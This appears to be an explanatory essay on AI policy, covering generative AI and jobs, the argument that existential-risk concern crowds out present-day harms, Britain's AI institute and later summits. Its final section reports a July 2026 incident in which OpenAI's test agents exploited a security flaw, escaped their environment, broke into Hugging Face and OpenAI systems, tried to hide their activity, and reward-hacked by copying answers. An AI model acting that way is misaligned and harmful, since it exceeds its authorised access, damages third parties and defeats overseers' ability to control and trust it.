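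### Generative AI and jobs

In October 2023 Ann Kristin Glenster and Sam Gilbert published a policy brief on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Neff co-signed the foreword. Glenster and Gilbert advised Britain to concentrate on applying AI models throughout the economy instead of trying to build its own, and called for an AI bill and money for skills. They expressly set aside the debate about existential risk. Doing so is a sensible way to keep a policy brief short and implies no view on whether the risk is real.

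The advice is hard to reconcile with Neff's warning that same month that a few firms might control infrastructure every business needs. A country that applies other people's models depends on the companies that own them. Training people to use the models would not reduce this dependence, though regulation could.

The emphasis on skills fits her remark on LBC that people needed to look at what was happening to their jobs. The evidence on jobs is mixed. A 2025 study from King's College London, which the TUC cites, found that British firms highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%. Average pay in those firms rose by more than £1,300, but some of that rise may come from the loss of the lowest-paid staff, which raises the average even if nobody's pay goes up.

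Research from 2026 in the same submission gives mixed evidence. Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla argued that exposure to AI does not by itself predict job losses. If software takes over one task, the person doing the remaining tasks may become more valuable, and cheaper output may bring in more customers. Jobs made up of only a few tasks are much more vulnerable. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied employees at an American technology company who had adopted AI voluntarily. The employees worked faster, took on other people's tasks and worked during more of the day. A third study, published in March by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, found that workers' share of income had fallen in European regions with more AI patents.

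The TUC chose these studies for a submission that focused on problems, so they probably lean towards bad news. Some of its evidence is also out of date. It cites a finding that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, but the researchers tested tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than those on sale in late 2026. Even the TUC considers a rapid collapse in employment unlikely. The evidence for Neff's concern is strongest for young people looking for a first job and for the quality of the work that remains.

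The 2024 bill would do little for the first of those groups. It governs decisions about particular employees, workers and jobseekers, and a company that stops advertising junior posts makes no such decision.

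## Does concern about existential risk crowd out present-day harms?

Neff warned that concern about existential risk might blind people to present-day harms. Some critics in 2023 went further, saying that this concern was already misleading regulators and that the risk was a fantasy. Several researchers who feared extinction replied that both problems needed many of the same remedies.

### Neff among the critics and defenders

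Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender took the strongest position. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused corporate labs of directing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They wanted policymakers to focus instead on wrongful arrests, discrimination in health care and wage theft through algorithmic management.

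Neff works on mostly the same harms as Hanna and Bender, but she did not call existential risk imaginary. They dismissed it partly because they believed that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. That view has become hard to defend, but the harms they listed don't depend on it.

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained instead that the AI Safety Summit's organisers had defined safety too narrowly. In the University of Oxford's collection of reactions to the summit, *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, he said they were in effect ignoring a decade of work that had already produced technical and legal answers to the risks of existing AI. He wanted "hard regulation" and thought frontier AI was becoming an excuse to avoid it. He said the summit felt like "a step in the wrong direction". Neff also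 wanted legislation, but she was less critical of the summit.

On the other side, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped write the May 2023 statement on extinction and collect its signatures, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present-day harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that engineers cannot reliably make AI do what they intend. An American health system wanted an algorithm to allocate care by need, but the algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

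Brauner and Chan proposed four shared remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social impact. Audits and human oversight would help the employee who lost her job over a keystroke score, and the TUC's bill relied on similar measures. Monitoring large computing clusters would not help her, because software that counts keystrokes needs little computing power. Brauner and Chan accepted that work on the two problems "sometimes differs".

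Jess Whittlestone's view was probably closest to Neff's. She led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and advised government officials before the summit. She told Time that there were some trade-offs between the two concerns but also many common solutions, such as more scrutiny of technology companies. Although she had mostly worked on extreme risks, she was "almost worrying" that attention to them had gone too far. She thought inequality, disinformation and concentrated power were getting too little attention in British policy. Her view is useful evidence because she had no professional reason to play down extreme risks.

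*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives people who care only about extinction a further reason to work on present-day harms. It argues that damage to society and politics from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. The paper proposes ways this might happen but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

### What the distraction argument needs

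The distraction argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Politicians, funders and journalists have limited time and money for AI, so what they give to existential risk may come at the expense of present-day harms.
2. Concern about existential risk has in fact had this effect.
3. The neglected work on present-day harms matters more than what the attention to existential risk achieves.
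4. Therefore, concern about existential risk is a harmful distraction.

Although time and money are limited, the time a minister spends on extinction might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Hearing about one danger from a technology can also make people curious about its other dangers. To show that concern about extinction crowds out present-day harms, critics need to say what would have happened without it. Lulu Shi, an Oxford education researcher, said in the university's collection that the summit's emphasis on long-term risks drew focus away from existing ones, such as surveillance. In the same collection, Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor of public management, wrote that the alternative to the summit "was nothing at all", which, if true, means the summit itself displaced very little.

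The judgement of importance is harder to test. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to an editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he put at about one in ten million flights.

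One worry is that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His rule is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a government deciding how to spend its next million pounds must also consider what the money would achieve. A right to an explanation would reliably help dismissed workers, while nobody knows how much a given research grant reduces the risk of extinction. Price wanted one community to work on both existential risk and present-day harms.

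In January 2025, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, a group of philosophers and other researchers, tested a more detailed version of the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present-day harms.

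They found little support for most of these claims. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if concern about existential risk drew attention away from present-day harms.

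Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", though they allowed that some distraction could occur. Their examples come mostly from the United States, so they provide little evidence about Neff's complaint about Britain. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it does not make the reasoning wrong.

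### Testing the claim on the public

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

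Participants in the treatment groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, and how large their impact would be.

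The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
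| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

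The fall did not reappear in the larger June experiment. But half of the May sample was British and the whole June sample was American, so the June result can't rule out a real effect in Britain. The paper's title also slightly overstates the finding, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

People also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This gives some support to Neff's claim that the summit's agenda left out what most people cared about.

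Even perfect evidence about public opinion would not show whether governments are distracted. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a minister with one slot for a bill has to choose. Officials, donors and editors may also respond more to company heads or foreign governments than to the public. If voters mostly worry about jobs and misinformation while a summit concentrates on loss of control, public opinion has not set the summit's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

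### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an earlier review of what happened to laws, web searches and charitable grants in 2023. That October, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a leading AI ethics group, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

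The evidence from web searches is weaker. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other estimated effects were too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates also assume that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which the reviewer admitted was unrealistic.

The reviewer worked in AI governance and leaned towards the AI safety side, but still counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out. The larger problem is that foundations take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the public alarm. The figures make a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics very unlikely, but don't rule out a slower shift in money or staff.

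### Why Britain's AI institute dropped bias

The British government's AI Safety Institute is a better test, because its written remit changed. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for testing AI: misuse, societal impacts, the security of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute planned to build on the work of existing bodies, including Responsible AI UK, in which Neff had a leading role. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the Bletchley summit, told a parliamentary committee that the organisers saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety".

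Concern about catastrophe helped create a public body with money and staff, and ministers also asked it to work on bias. At that stage, efforts to address present-day harms had benefited somewhat from the alarm about extinction.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security. Those assurances are hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit, which included a promise to study bias, unless that promise was never a serious one.

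According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" and could not tell whether ministers still had a plan for harms they had promised to tackle. Kyle answered in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition for fairness projects and its work on AI assurance.

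Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the change. The announcement emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are present-day harms. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work on the abuse imagery Neff had discussed on *Woman's Hour*. Kyle told Parliament that AI models might themselves become dangerous, but only late in a statement mostly about crime and national security.

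Politics and economic growth fit the timing better. In Paris that week, JD Vance, the American vice-president, had criticised excessive caution about AI, and according to Fortune (2025), Kyle sounded "a very similar note". The British announcement also promoted a new partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Still, the institute's original focus on frontier AI may have made bias easier to drop, because ministers could present bias as a side issue.

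The AI Security Institute kept some of its research on society. In October 2026 its homepage featured a large study of how chatbots persuade people, and manipulation and persuasion were among the societal impacts in its 2023 remit.

People worried about frontier AI did not get the law they wanted either. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them. The institute still depends on the goodwill of AI companies to see models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called it "highly effective" but noted that it has no legal power to demand access. Ministers gained a new power to make rules on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content,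 but had not used it by October 2026.

The TUC's bill and the promised law on frontier AI both stalled. If concern about existential risk were taking up the time available for legislation, the frontier law should have done better. A general reluctance to regulate explains both failures more simply. Ministers had settled on a light-touch approach in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before prime ministers began talking about extinction.

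### The later summits

Later international summits moved away from Bletchley's agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and made the future of work, Neff's subject, one of five themes, giving it a place it had lacked in Britain. India called the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Time at a summit is limited, so a broader programme leaves less of it for discussing loss of control.

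The host governments had their own reasons for broadening the agenda, which didn't depend on believing that existential risk was a distraction. France wanted investment, and India wanted AI to serve development.

The change is also a rough test of whether shifting attention away from existential risk helps with present-day harms. In Britain it brought little obvious benefit. The government refused to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about security. It dropped bias from the institute's work in the same week, and later that year it left the TUC's rules on AI out of the Employment Rights Act.

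A single meeting can also cover both concerns without much trouble. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a panel on a newly published AI safety report. Alondra Nelson, one of the social scientists Neff had been glad to see invited to Bletchley, spoke on the panel about manipulation, anxiety over jobs and the loss of autonomy. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extinction, was also on the panel and called for international agreements on AI risk.

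### The break-in of July 2026

Critics in 2023 often called loss of control "speculative", and at the time it was. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit security flaws. The agents found a flaw unknown to the software's makers, used it to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described OpenAI's first account.

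A fuller report followed in August. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Rough adds that they tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

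In 2023 British officials judged that existing systems lacked the skill to escape human control. The agents of 2026 had some of that skill, but their goals were much narrower than those in the extinction scenarios. OpenAI says they were trying to complete their tests, and its investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

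Brauner and Chan had described this fault, in which an AI system does what its training rewarded instead of what its developers wanted. It is not evidence that AI will kill everyone. Breaking into servers to pass a test falls far short of defeating every human attempt to regain control, and the agents had no known aim beyond the test. But it is no longer fair to call AI agents escaping their developers' control "speculative". Extinction is still speculative, although anyone who dismissed it because AI lacked the skill to escape should now think it more likely.

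The break-in also did present-day harm, and some of its causes were human. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company and that other states asked it to preserve documents. These states are treating an AI system's escape as a matter of corporate responsibility, as critics such as Mittelstadt had wanted for more familiar harms.

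By October, British ministers had announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, while their rules on workplace monitoring were still under consideration in December. This looks a little like crowding out, but governments usually respond to emergencies faster than they change employment law.
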